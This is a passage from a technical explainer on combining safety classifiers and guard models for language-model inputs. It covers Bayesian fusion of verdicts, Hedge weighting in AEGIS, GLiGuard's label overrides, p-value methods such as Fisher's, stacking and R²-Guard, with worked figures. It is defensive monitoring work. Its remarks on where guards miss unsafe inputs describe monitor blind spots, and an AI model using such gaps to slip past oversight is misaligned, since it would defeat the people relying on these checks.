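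Detectors need a more general formula because their two error rates differ and unsafe inputs are rare. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, supplied one for sensors. It follows from Bayes' rule, which updates the odds that an input is unsafe. If a detector flags the input, the odds are multiplied by d/f, the probability of a flag on an unsafe input divided by the probability of a flag on a safe one. If it passes the input, the odds are multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Under conditional independence, each member contributes its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, where b is the base rate:

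log-odds = ln(b/(1 − b)) + Σ (members that flag) ln(dᵢ/fᵢ) + Σ (members that pass) ln((1 − dᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ)).

The system flags the input if the sum exceeds a chosen threshold. With a base rate of 1%, the sum starts at −4.60, and A, B and C add the following amounts.

| Detector | If it flags | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3.81 | −2.28 |
| B | +4.38 | −1.60 |
| C | +4.25 | −1.19 |

Classifier A has the highest detection rate, but its flags get the least weight because it raises twice as many false alarms as the others do. When it doesn't flag an input, that verdict gets the most weight because A rarely misses an unsafe input.

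If A flags an input and the other two pass it, the total is −4.60 + 3.81 − 1.60 − 1.19 = −3.58, which gives odds of about 1 to 36, or a 2.7% chance that the input is unsafe. If A and B flag it and C passes it, the total is 2.40, which gives a 92% chance. Here are all eight patterns, with the expected number of inputs in each.

| Which detectors flag | Unsafe inputs | Safe inputs | Chance that the input is unsafe |
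|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 9,509 | 0.006% |
| C only | 1.4 | 96 | 1.4% |
| B only | 2.4 | 96 | 2.4% |
| A only | 5.4 | 194 | 2.7% |
| B and C | 5.6 | 1.0 | 85% |
| A and C | 12.6 | 2.0 | 87% |
| A and B | 21.6 | 2.0 | 92% |
| All three | 50.4 | 0.02 | over 99.9% |

An input with two flags is far more likely to be unsafe than an input with one. Flagging every input that is more likely unsafe than safe therefore amounts to the 2-of-3 rule, and weighting the classifiers gives the same decisions as counting their flags. The weights start to matter if misses are much worse than false alarms. For example, a developer who flags every input with more than a 2% chance of being unsafe would act on a lone flag from A or B but not on one from C. C would then never affect the decision, so the developer could switch it off.

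The best rule also depends on the base rate. If half of the inputs were unsafe, as in many test sets, an input flagged only by A would have a 73% chance of being unsafe. The chance would be 71% for an input flagged only by B and 59% for one flagged only by C. Because even a lone flag would be more likely right than wrong, OR would have the highest accuracy. If a developer chose OR for that reason and then ran it on traffic with a 1% base rate, four out of five alarms would be false.

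A developer who doesn't know the base rate can set a false-alarm budget instead. Thomopoulos and his co-authors showed how to do this by ranking the patterns by how much more likely they are for unsafe inputs than for safe ones, then flagging patterns from the top of the list until the budget runs out. With A, B and C and a budget of 1%, all the patterns with two or more flags together use only 0.05%. The next pattern, a lone flag from A, would add 1.96% and exceed the budget. The developer can use the remainder only by flagging about half of the inputs with that pattern at random, which raises the detection rate from 90.2% to 92.8%.

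The gaps between patterns are so wide because a yes-or-no verdict contains little of the information a detector measured. Thomopoulos and colleagues estimated the loss for their four sensors by assuming that each one takes a single measurement with normally distributed noise. Adding up the raw measurements detects 99.98% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The 2-of-4 rule detects slightly fewer and has a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, fourteen times as high.

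Chair and Varshney's formula is limited in practice because it assumes that the verdicts are conditionally independent and requires the true error rates. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) removes the independence assumption by adding correlation coefficients for every pair, triple and larger group of detectors. The result reduces to Chair and Varshney's rule when all the coefficients are zero. Three detectors have four coefficients for unsafe inputs and four for safe ones, but ten detectors have 1,013 of each, far too many to estimate from a few hundred unsafe examples. With only three detectors, it is simpler to count how often each of the eight possible patterns of verdicts occurs in labelled data.

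*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes estimating the error rates without labels. For each detector, it sorts the merged verdicts of all the others into reliable and unreliable ones, then treats the merged verdict as the truth and counts how often the detector agrees with it. This could work well if the detectors err independently. If several make the same mistake, though, their merged verdict will be wrong, and a detector that correctly disagrees will look unreliable.

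### Learning weights from feedback

Error rates also change as users, attackers and policies change. One response is to keep adjusting the weights while the system runs. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) applied a well-studied method of this kind to guard models at NVIDIA.

They trained three guard models on conversations that human annotators had labelled, some as "needs caution" because they were ambiguous. Two of the guards started from Llama Guard, an existing guard model. The "defensive" one was trained to treat ambiguous conversations as unsafe and the "permissive" one to treat them as safe. The third started from a larger general-purpose model with 43 billion parameters. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the permissive guard had the highest F1 (0.77), followed by the large one (0.71) and the defensive one (0.68). On the team's own test set, the large guard had the highest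 F1 (0.89) and the permissive one the lowest (0.76). A developer who doesn't know which dataset future traffic will resemble therefore can't tell which guard to use.

The method, called exponential weights or Hedge, works as follows:

1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. When an input arrives, collect each member's verdict. Pick one member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and use its verdict.
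3. Get feedback on whether the input was really unsafe.
4. Multiply each member's weight by e^(−η·loss), where the loss is 1 if the member was wrong and 0 if it was right. Then return to step 2.

Ghosh and colleagues set the learning rate, η, to 0.05 in their main run, so each error reduces a member's weight by about 5%. A member that has made 20 more errors than another has 37% as much weight, and one that has made 100 more has less than 1%. Their system, which they call an ensemble, relies on one member at a time instead of taking a vote, and it gradually learns which member to rely on most.

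The method is appealing because it guarantees a limit on its regret, the number of extra errors it can expect to make compared with the member that turns out to be best. Ghosh and colleagues state that after T inputs with N members, the regret is at most proportional to √(T log N). The standard proof is short and also gives the constant. In it, L is the method's expected number of errors and L* is the best member's number of errors.

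- The total weight starts at N. It can never fall below the weight of the best member, which ends at e^(−ηL*).
- If the method has probability ℓ of erring on an input, the update multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). (This step uses a result called Hoeffding's lemma.) After T inputs, the total is therefore at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
- The upper limit must be at least as large as the lower one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

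The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound √((T/2) ln N). With four members and 10,000 labelled inputs, the bound is about 83 extra errors. The proof doesn't require the members to be independent or future inputs to resemble past ones, so the guarantee holds even where the voting formulas fail.

But the guarantee is relative to the best single member, which may not be very good. On the 10,000 inputs in the example, A makes 208 errors, B makes 119 and C makes 129. The 2-of-3 rule makes about 15, but the method can't use it unless it is a member, because the method only chooses among its members. A combination rule can be a member too. If the four members are A, B, C and the 2-of-3 rule, the method should make at most about 98 errors, fewer than B makes.

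A plain count of errors also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a program that never flags anything were competing with A, B and C, the method would come to give it the most weight, because it makes only 100 errors. Counting a miss as worse than a false alarm can prevent this, but the bound then grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. The bound is also loose when unsafe inputs are rare, since 83 extra errors could mean missing 83 of the 100 unsafe inputs. It is more reassuring over a million inputs, where it allows about 833 extra errors compared with 10,000 unsafe inputs.

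The method also needs feedback on the right answer for every input. Ghosh and colleagues expect a company's compliance staff to provide it, but the staff can't label everything, and running every guard on every input would cost too much. They therefore propose alternating between two phases. During a short adaptation phase, all the guards run and the staff give feedback until one guard emerges as the best. That guard then works alone for a much longer compliance phase while the staff monitor it, before another round of adaptation. This is affordable, but the guarantee covers only the inputs that received feedback. Most of the time, the system is a single detector and misses whatever that detector misses. The feedback also has to include a sample of the inputs that the system passed, because a team that reviews only flagged inputs won't find the harmful ones that got through.

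Ghosh and colleagues tested the method by feeding it OpenAI's moderation dataset one prompt at a time, with GPT-4 judging whether each verdict was right. They report that it approached the performance of the best guard. They also tried adding a small perturbation to the weights, because the basic method is slow to abandon a guard that starts to do badly. If one guard has made 100 fewer errors than its rival and then begins to err on 10% more of the inputs, the rival needs about 1,000 labelled inputs to catch up. The perturbed version did better when the ranking of the guards changed over time.

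This is a fairly weak test. Ghosh and colleagues plot the results without giving final detection or false-alarm rates, and they do not compare the method with a simple vote among the same three guards. Because GPT-4 supplied the feedback, the method learned which guard's verdicts matched GPT-4's, including GPT-4's mistakes.

### Letting one label override another

A single guard can produce several verdicts. *GLiGuard* describes a small network that assigns several labels at once: safe or unsafe, any of 14 harm categories, and any of 11 jailbreak strategies. Its developers at Fastino Labs tested letting the extra labels override the safety label. A harm category changes a "safe" verdict to "unsafe", and for prompts a jailbreak label can do the same. These overrides are OR rules, so they cannot lower the detection rate or the false-alarm rate.

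The developers compared four versions of the rule on five sets of prompts. These are the F1 scores, with the best in each column in bold.

| An input is unsafe if the network assigns | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "unsafe" label | **73.0** | **85.7** | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| "Unsafe" or a harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | **87.5** | **87.7** |
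| "Unsafe" or a jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | **98.7** | **99.3** | 87.4 | 87.3 |

The overrides helped on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain a high proportion of clearly harmful or adversarial prompts, and hurt on OpenAI Moderation, where they caused more false alarms on borderline prompts. This is expected from an OR rule, because when most prompts are unsafe, there are few safe ones to flag by mistake, and the extra detections outweigh the false alarms. The jailbreak label added little, probably because the safety label already catches most jailbreaks. Using the jailbreak label alongside the harm categories lowered the average from 87.7 to 87.3.

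The developers also tested the harm override on language models' answers. It raised F1 on HarmBench from 88.9 to 91.0 but lowered it slightly on the other three datasets: SafeRLHF (84.9 to 84.5), BeaverTails (82.0 to 81.1), and XSTest, the test for excessive caution (75.0 to 74.3). The average stayed at 82.7. The developers kept the override anyway so that prompts and answers would follow the same rule.

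Some of the apparent false alarms may be errors in the datasets. When the developers inspected a sample of GLiGuard's mistakes, they found prompts that a benchmark had labelled safe although the user asked for a hit man or for the size of a fatal dose. Other mistakes were clearly classification errors, such as flagging a question about family gatherings as hateful. OR may therefore have caused fewer false alarms than the scores suggest, but nobody has relabelled the data to check.

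The evidence for using the harm override on prompts is an average gain of 0.7 points, almost all of it from two of the five datasets. The developers also chose the rule using the same benchmarks on which they report GLiGuard's main results, so those results may be slightly inflated. The safety label did best by itself on OpenAI Moderation, which may be the better guide to ordinary traffic, where unsafe prompts are rare.

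GLiGuard has one more override, which works in the opposite direction. If the network classifies an answer as a refusal, the verdict becomes "safe". This can remove false alarms on polite refusals, but it can also mark a harmful answer as safe if the network misclassifies it as a refusal. The developers did not test this rule separately.

They also did not compare the overrides with the simpler change of lowering the threshold for labeling an input unsafe. The network calculates a probability that each input is unsafe and assigns the likelier label, so lowering the threshold would have much the same effect as an override. Without a comparison at equal false-alarm rates, it is unclear whether the harm categories provide new information or just make the guard stricter.

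## Combining numerical scores

A verdict records only which side of a threshold a score fell on. Suppose two detectors return scores from 0 to 1 and each flags anything above 0.5. An input that scores 0.49 on both detectors passes, and so does one that scores 0.01 on both. A rule that uses only the verdicts must treat these inputs alike, but a rule that uses the scores can flag the first because two near misses are suspicious. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) plotted the scores of out-of-distribution detectors against each other. Familiar and unfamiliar images separated better in these plots than on either score alone, although the researchers had picked detectors with little correlation to illustrate the point.

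Raw scores rarely share a scale, so averaging them directly can give badly wrong results. For example, a probe might return values between −40 and 40 while a guard model returns a probability between 0 and 1. The guard can then change their average by at most 0.5, while the probe can change it by up to 40, so the probe determines the result in nearly every case. Even two probabilities may not be comparable, because an overconfident guard gives 0.99 to inputs that a well-calibrated one would give 0.8.

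### Putting scores on a common scale

Min-max scaling replaces a score s with (s − min)/(max − min), where the minimum and maximum are taken from the scores on a sample of inputs. It is simple, but one extreme score in the sample squeezes all the others into a narrow band. New inputs can also get scaled scores outside the range from 0 to 1.

Z-scoring subtracts the average score of known safe inputs and divides by their standard deviation. *TriScore* (2026), which merges three out-of-distribution scores, describes averaging z-scores as the standard approach for detectors that work on an already trained network. However, *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) points out that z-scoring equalises only the centre and spread of the scores, not the shape of their distribution. This matters most in the tails, where detectors operate. If the scores of safe inputs follow a bell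 curve, about one safe input in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above the average. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, about one in 55 does. A z-score of 3 is therefore much stronger evidence from a detector with bell-curve scores than from one with exponential scores.

Calibration converts each score into the probability that the input is unsafe, usually by fitting a curve to labelled examples. Probabilities have a clear meaning, and Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. But fitting the curve requires both safe and unsafe examples, and the resulting probabilities, like precision, hold only where unsafe inputs are as common as they were in those examples.

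Dadalto and colleagues prefer to convert scores to p-values. A detector's p-value for an input is the share of known safe inputs that the detector scores as equally or more suspicious. If 40 of 1,000 safe inputs score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.04. Safe inputs get p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores, so flagging everything at or below 0.01 gives a false-alarm rate of about 1% for any detector. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives this comparability across detectors as the reason p-values are much easier to combine than raw scores.

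The conversion needs only safe examples, which most developers have plenty of. With 1,000 examples, however, a one-in-a-thousand score and a one-in-a-million score get the same p-value, because both exceed every score in the sample. Developers often add one to both the count and the sample size so that no p-value is exactly zero. The safe examples also have to resemble real traffic, or the false-alarm rate will miss its target, as it did for Tehabsim and colleagues.

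Apart from ties, these conversions do not change the order in which a single detector ranks inputs, so they do not change its ROC curve. They matter only when its scores are combined with another detector's.

### The best possible rule

If a developer knew exactly how the members' scores were distributed, there would be no need to choose among rules. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the best test compares the likelihood of the evidence under the two hypotheses. For a set of scores, this is the ratio

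Λ = p(s₁, …, sₙ | unsafe) / p(s₁, …, sₙ | safe).

The system flags an input if Λ exceeds a threshold, and no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate. Chair and Varshney's formula for verdicts is a special case where each classifier outputs a flag or a pass instead of a score, and it also assumes conditional independence.

Suppose two detectors' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Both curves are centred on 0 for safe inputs. For unsafe inputs, the stronger detector's curve is centred on 2 and the weaker one's on 1. If the scores are conditionally independent, the logarithm of Λ is 2s₁ + s₂ minus a constant, so the best rule is a weighted sum that gives the stronger detector twice the weight. The table shows detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the last column, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 among both safe and unsafe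 inputs.

| Rule | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger detector alone | 37% | 37% |
| Weaker detector alone | 9% | 9% |
| Plain average | 42% | 28% |
| Likelihood ratio | 46% | 37% |

The plain average gets about half of the available gain when the scores are independent, but does worse than the stronger detector alone when they are correlated. The likelihood ratio avoids this by giving the weaker detector a weight of zero, because at this correlation its score adds no information to the stronger detector's.

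In practice, nobody knows the distributions. Dadalto and colleagues note that the optimal test is unattainable for out-of-distribution detection because the unfamiliar inputs could come from any distribution. Safe inputs are easier to sample, but the joint distribution of many scores is still hard to estimate. Dividing each of three scores into ten bands gives 1,000 combinations to count, and 14 scores give 100 trillion. All the rules below are ways to combine scores without knowing the distributions.

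### Products, averages and maxima

*On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) derives the common rules for combining scores from Bayes' rule and shows what each one assumes. Let uᵢ be member i's probability that an input is unsafe, n the number of members and b the base rate.

The product rule assumes that the members' evidence is conditionally independent. It compares the support for "unsafe", b^−(n−1) · Π uᵢ, with the support for "safe", (1 − b)^−(n−1) · Π (1 − uᵢ). The powers of b and 1 − b correct for the base rate b, which every uᵢ already includes and which the products would otherwise count n times. Suppose the base rate is 1% and each of two members gives a probability of 10%. The support for "unsafe" is 0.1²/0.01 = 1 and the support for "safe" is 0.9²/0.99 = 0.82, so the combined probability is 55%. It is higher than either member's 10% because each member's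 evidence raises the odds elevenfold, so the two together raise them 121-fold.

The sum rule needs a further assumption, that no member's probability strays far from the base rate. One writes uᵢ = b(1 + δᵢ), multiplies out the product and drops every term that contains two or more δs. This leaves

(1 − n)b + Σ uᵢ.

In the example, the sum rule gives −0.01 + 0.2 = 19%. This is well below 55% because the rule assumes that each δ is small, and here each δ is 9. If the two classes are equally likely beforehand, the sum rule is equivalent to comparing the members' average probabilities.

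The maximum rule replaces every term in the sum with the largest one. In Kittler and colleagues' version, each class's score is the highest probability that any member gives it, so the most confident member determines the decision. Suppose three members put the probability of "unsafe" at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, with a base rate of one half. The average is 0.60, so the sum rule flags the input. The maximum rule passes it because the third member's probability of "safe" is 0.99, which is higher than any member's probability of "unsafe". The product rule also passes it, narrowly, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081 is less than 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Developers of safeguards usually use "maximum rule" to mean a simpler rule that flags the input if the highest "unsafe" score exceeds a threshold. This is the OR rule with the same threshold for every member, and requiring the lowest score to exceed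 that threshold is the AND rule.

Kittler and colleagues tested the rules on two tasks. In the first, they verified the identity of 37 people from a frontal photograph, a profile photograph and a voice recording. They measured performance on this task by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. In the second, they used four different classifiers to read 2,213 handwritten digits.

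| Rule | Identity: equal error rate | Digits: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 1.4% | 94.8% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 98.1% |
| Median | 1.2% | 98.2% |
| Majority vote | not tested | 98.0% |
| Product | 1.4% | 84.7% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 93.9% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 86.0% |

The sum rule makes the least realistic assumptions but did best or nearly best on both tasks. The product rule did worse on the digits than any of the four classifiers alone. If one classifier gives the correct digit a probability of zero, the product is zero whatever the other three give, and some of these classifiers often gave zeros.

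Kittler and colleagues attribute the difference to how errors in the probabilities affect each result. If member i's estimate is off by eᵢ, the product changes by a factor of about 1 + Σ (eᵢ/uᵢ), so an error in a small probability has a large effect. The sum changes by a factor of 1 + Σeᵢ/Σuᵢ. Suppose two members report 0.8 and 0.7, and a third reports 0.02 when the right figure is 0.04. The error halves the product but lowers the sum by only about 1%.

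The digit test is better evidence than the test with 37 people, where wrongly rejecting one person adds 2.7 percentage points to the error rate. Even on the digits, the sum rule left some useful information unused, because at least one classifier had the right answer for 30 of the 43 digits that the rule misread.

A safety decision has two classes instead of ten, so the choice between averaging and multiplying matters less. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (2001) proves that with two classes and two classifiers, arithmetic and geometric means give the same decisions if each classifier's probabilities add up to one. This is because u₁u₂ exceeds (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂) exactly when u₁ + u₂ exceeds 1, where u₁ and u₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities that the input is unsafe. The equivalence no longer holds if the developer adds a third classifier or moves the threshold away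 from one half, as most do when unsafe inputs are rare.

### Combining p-values

Statisticians have long combined p-values from separate studies of the same question, and Dadalto and colleagues borrowed their methods. The best known is Fisher's. For k members it computes

X = −2 · Σ ln pᵢ.

If the p-values of safe inputs are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. If two members assign p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 to an input, then X = −2 × (−3.219 − 2.303) = 11.04. With two members, the chance that a safe input scores X or higher is e^(−X/2) · (1 + X/2), which here is 0.004 × 6.52 = 0.026. The system would flag the input at an allowed false-alarm rate of 5% but not at 1%.

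The 0.004 in this calculation is the product of the two p-values. It can't serve as the combined p-value, because a safe input can reach the same product with many other pairs of p-values, such as 0.01 and 0.40. The factor of 6.52 accounts for all of them.

Other rules condense the p-values differently. Here are the combined p-values that five rules give to two hypothetical inputs, assuming independence.

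| Rule | What it uses | Members give 0.04 and 0.10 | Members give 0.001 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tippett | Smallest p-value | 0.078 | 0.002 |
| Fisher | Product | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Stouffer | Sum, after converting to bell-curve scores | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Edgington | Average | 0.010 | 0.41 |
| Wilkinson | Largest p-value | 0.010 | 0.81 |

Tippett's rule flags an input when one member gives strong evidence that it is unsafe, regardless of the other member's score. Wilkinson's rule flags an input only if every member gives at least some evidence that it is unsafe. Fisher's method detects both kinds of input fairly well, so it is a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know what unsafe inputs will look like.

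If the members tend to give low p-values to the same safe inputs, all the figures in the table are too small except Tippett's, which are too large. Tippett's rule becomes too cautious because members that raise their false alarms together give safe inputs fewer separate chances to get a low p-value. The other four rules count the members' low p-values as separate evidence even when they have the same cause. For example, if both detectors react to odd spelling, a harmless prompt full of typing errors gets a low p-value from each, and Fisher's method counts the spelling twice. If one detector is a copy of the other, an input with a p-value of 0.04 from both gets a combined p-value of 0.012, although 4% of safe inputs get p-values at least that low from both detectors. A developer who flagged inputs with a combined p-value of 0.012 or less would expect 1.2% false alarms but get 4%.

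Brown's correction keeps the statistic X but compares it with a scaled chi-squared distribution. The developer measures the mean E and variance V of X on safe inputs, divides X by c = V/(2E), and uses 2E²/V degrees of freedom instead of 2k. If the logarithms of the two p-values in the example have a correlation of 0.5, then c is 1.5, the degrees of freedom are 2.67, and the combined p-value rises from 0.026 to about 0.047. With a correlation of 1, it would be 0.063. Hartung's method corrects Stouffer's rule in a similar way.

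Some rules stay valid however the p-values depend on each other. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses a family of such rules, due to Vovk and Wang, to merge p-values from several layers of a language model. One rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of p-values, which gives 0.08 in the example. Another doubles the average and gives 0.14. The guarantee makes these rules more conservative, and neither would flag the input even at a 5% false-alarm rate.

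A developer with plenty of safe examples can avoid the theory by treating the combined statistic as a new score and ranking it among safe inputs again. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this between two rounds of merging. Like Brown's correction, re-ranking gives the right false-alarm rate without changing which inputs rank as most suspicious, so it can't restore the detection that the system loses when two members measure the same thing.

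### Learned combiners

Instead of choosing a rule, a developer can learn one from data. In stacking, which Wolpert introduced in 1992, a second model takes the members' scores as its inputs and learns to predict the label:

1. Divide the labelled examples into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train the members on the rest, and record their scores on the part they have not seen. Repeat this for each part.
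3. Train the second model on the recorded scores.

The second model is often a logistic regression, which adds up the scores with learned weights (log-odds = w₀ + Σ wᵢsᵢ). The weights correct for differences in scale and for correlation between the scores. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, a logistic regression with enough data would give the weaker detector a weight near zero.

Stacking needs labelled safe and unsafe examples, and the unsafe ones should resemble those the system will face. Step 2 guards against the most obvious way to overfit. A member that has memorised its training examples scores them perfectly, so a second model trained on those scores would give it far too much weight. Developers who combine ready-made guard models run the same risk if one of the guards was trained on the public dataset that supplies their labelled examples. With a small sample, such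 as 30 unsafe examples for 14 members, some weights will reflect chance. Even a large sample may contain only old kinds of attack, and a detector that was useless against those may be the one that catches the next kind. Novello and colleagues list earlier systems that fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum or a random forest to out-of-distribution scores. Dadalto and colleagues avoid such methods because no sample of unfamiliar inputs is representative.

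*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) replaces some of the data with knowledge written as logical rules. It applies these rules to probabilities for separate harm categories, which come from three existing classifiers (OpenAI's moderation tool, LlamaGuard and ToxicChat-T5). Some rules connect a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and others connect two categories, such as "instructions for self-harm implies self-harm". Each rule has a weight, so breaking it counts against a conclusion without ruling it out.

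The reasoning uses a Markov logic network, which scores every possible combination of true and false labels. The score is the probability the classifiers give that combination, multiplied by e^w for each rule of weight w that the combination obeys. Suppose the classifiers give "self-harm" a probability of 0.8 and "unsafe" a probability of 0.4, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2.

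| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from the classifiers | Obeys the rule | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| No | No | 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The two "unsafe" rows add up to 2.96 out of a total of 4.32, so the rule raises the probability of "unsafe" from 40% to 68%. Each added category doubles the number of rows, so Kang and Li also built a version that groups related categories and reasons about one group at a time. This version cut reasoning time by 94% with almost no change in performance.

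Kang and Li learned the weights in two ways, from labelled prompts and from simulated data. To simulate data, a program draws random category scores, discards those that contradict the rules between categories, and labels an example unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5. The two methods did about equally well on the two datasets where they compared them. The simulated version can't overfit to a set of real prompts, but it assumes that 0.5 means the same thing in every category. Both methods need trained classifiers and people to write the rules.

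Kang and Li compared the system with its members and with a rule that takes the maximum of the same category scores. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Dataset | Best single member | Maximum rule | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.926 |
| ToxicChat | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
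| XSTest | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.878 |
| Overkill | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.737 | 0.653 | 0.758 |

The maximum rule did worse than a single member on three of the six datasets. Its worst result was on TwinSafety, Kang and Li's own collection of safe and unsafe prompts with nearly identical wording, where one weak member's high scores can override a better member's scores. R²-Guard beat the best member on all six. This is good evidence that how scores are combined matters, since the maximum rule used the same scores. It is weaker evidence that logic in particular helps, because the comparison did not include a plain stacked model.

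R²-Guard's results on jailbreaks look even better but are harder to interpret. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged an average of 98.7% of harmful prompts under six jailbreak conditions, compared with 74.7% for the maximum rule. But the test set has no safe prompts, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate. R²-Guard also flagged 100% of the same prompts in their original form, compared with 88.3% for the maximum rule, so part of its lead may come from 0.5 being a stricter threshold for R²-Guard than for the maximum rule.

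Markov logic can also supplement a detector that doesn't use logical rules. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) takes an ordinary detector's score for how unusual an image is to the network, converts it to a p-value, and multiplies that by a score for how plausible the image's content is under a set of logical constraints.

### Two studies of out-of-distribution detection

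Out-of-distribution detection has been useful for testing these rules because researchers have published dozens of detectors that run on the same trained network. Two 2024 studies combined these detectors on a large scale.

Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 detectors of unfamiliar images for a ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Some detectors use the network's confidence in its answer, and others measure how far its internal activations lie from those of familiar images. The unfamiliar images came from eight other collections. The team converted every score to a p-value and combined all 14 with Fisher's method. These are the AUROC figures, in percent.

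| Unfamiliar images | Fisher's method | Best single member on that set |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| NINCO | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| Species | 88.7 | 88.2 |
| SSB-Easy | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| Places | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| iNaturalist | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| Textures | 96.4 | 98.4 |

Fisher's method averaged 89.8, compared with 88.4 for the member with the highest average. It beat the best member on four sets and lost to it on the other four. The losses matter less because the winning member was not always the same, and a developer could not have known which to pick. The combination was never far behind the best member, while each detector did poorly on at least one set.

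The choice of scale mattered less than the rule for combining scores. A plain average scored 89.1 after min-max scaling and 89.3 after either z-scoring or conversion to p-values. Fisher's method scored only half a point higher than the plain average. Using only the classifier that rated an input most unsafe scored between 87.4 and 88.5, and using only the one that rated it least unsafe scored between 85.6 and 86.7.

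On a more modern network, the ViT-L-16, combining did not help. Fisher's method averaged 96.1, while a detector called Mahalanobis reached 96.8 alone. The same detector had been the worst of the 14 on the ResNet-50, with 69.6. Combining also did not help when the team used the scores to track a network's falling accuracy as images became more corrupted. Fisher's method had a correlation of 0.96 with the true accuracy, and so did two of the simplest detectors on their own.

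The team then tried every possible subset of the 14 detectors. The best set of four averaged 91.4 on the ResNet-50, well above the full set's average, but finding it required labelled unfamiliar images. Without such labels, removing weak detectors is risky, and removing even the worst one did not necessarily improve the result.

Novello and colleagues made this selection the centre of their study. They started with 28 detectors and looked for the best sets of up to four, having noticed that larger sets seemed to bring no improvement or even did worse. They compared four rules:

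- A vote, in which at least half the members must flag the image. All members' thresholds move together so that each has the same false-alarm rate.
- The share of familiar images that score no higher than the new one on every member at once. The higher this share, the more suspicious the image.
- The same quantity, estimated with a copula, a formula that joins the distributions of single scores into a joint distribution.
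- A multidimensional ranking, which arranges familiar images in nested shells according to their scores and measures how far out the new image lies.

They searched for good sets by testing every pair, by building up sets one detector at a time, and by testing 1,000 random sets to see which detectors the best ones shared. The four rules and three searches make 12 combinations for each task. The tasks used networks trained on three image collections. "Near" images show new categories that resemble the familiar ones, and "far" images are more obviously different, such as textures or street numbers. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the searches used unfamiliar images from other collections as substitutes. All figures are AUROC in percent.

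| Task | Best single detector | 12 combinations, real unfamiliar images | 12 combinations, substitute images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7 | 90.2–91.1 | 90.2–91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3 | 95.6–96.8 | 93.1–96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4 | 80.3–82.2 | 80.3–82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6 | 88.0–90.7 | 82.4–89.2 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8 | 83.8–88.3 | 83.8–86.9 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0 | 94.2–95.8 | 91.2–94.0 |

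When the searches could use real unfamiliar images, all 12 combinations beat the best detector on each of the three far tasks. The largest gain was 4.5 points, on ImageNet-200's near images. On CIFAR-10's near images, though, most combinations gained nothing or lost up to half a point.

The gains shrink when the searches use substitutes for real unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-200's far images, seven of the 12 combinations then did worse than the best single detector and three did better. These results are still somewhat optimistic, because the team used real unfamiliar images to pick the winner from each shortlist. The main results are therefore closer to stacking than to Fisher's method. The combination rules need only familiar images, but choosing which detectors to combine requires examples of what the system is supposed to catch, and the choice can overfit to those examples.

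The elaborate rules did not clearly beat the simple ones. The vote was usually within a point or two of the best result. For sets of more than two members, the copula that assumes independence worked best. It multiplies the members' percentile ranks.

### Later results

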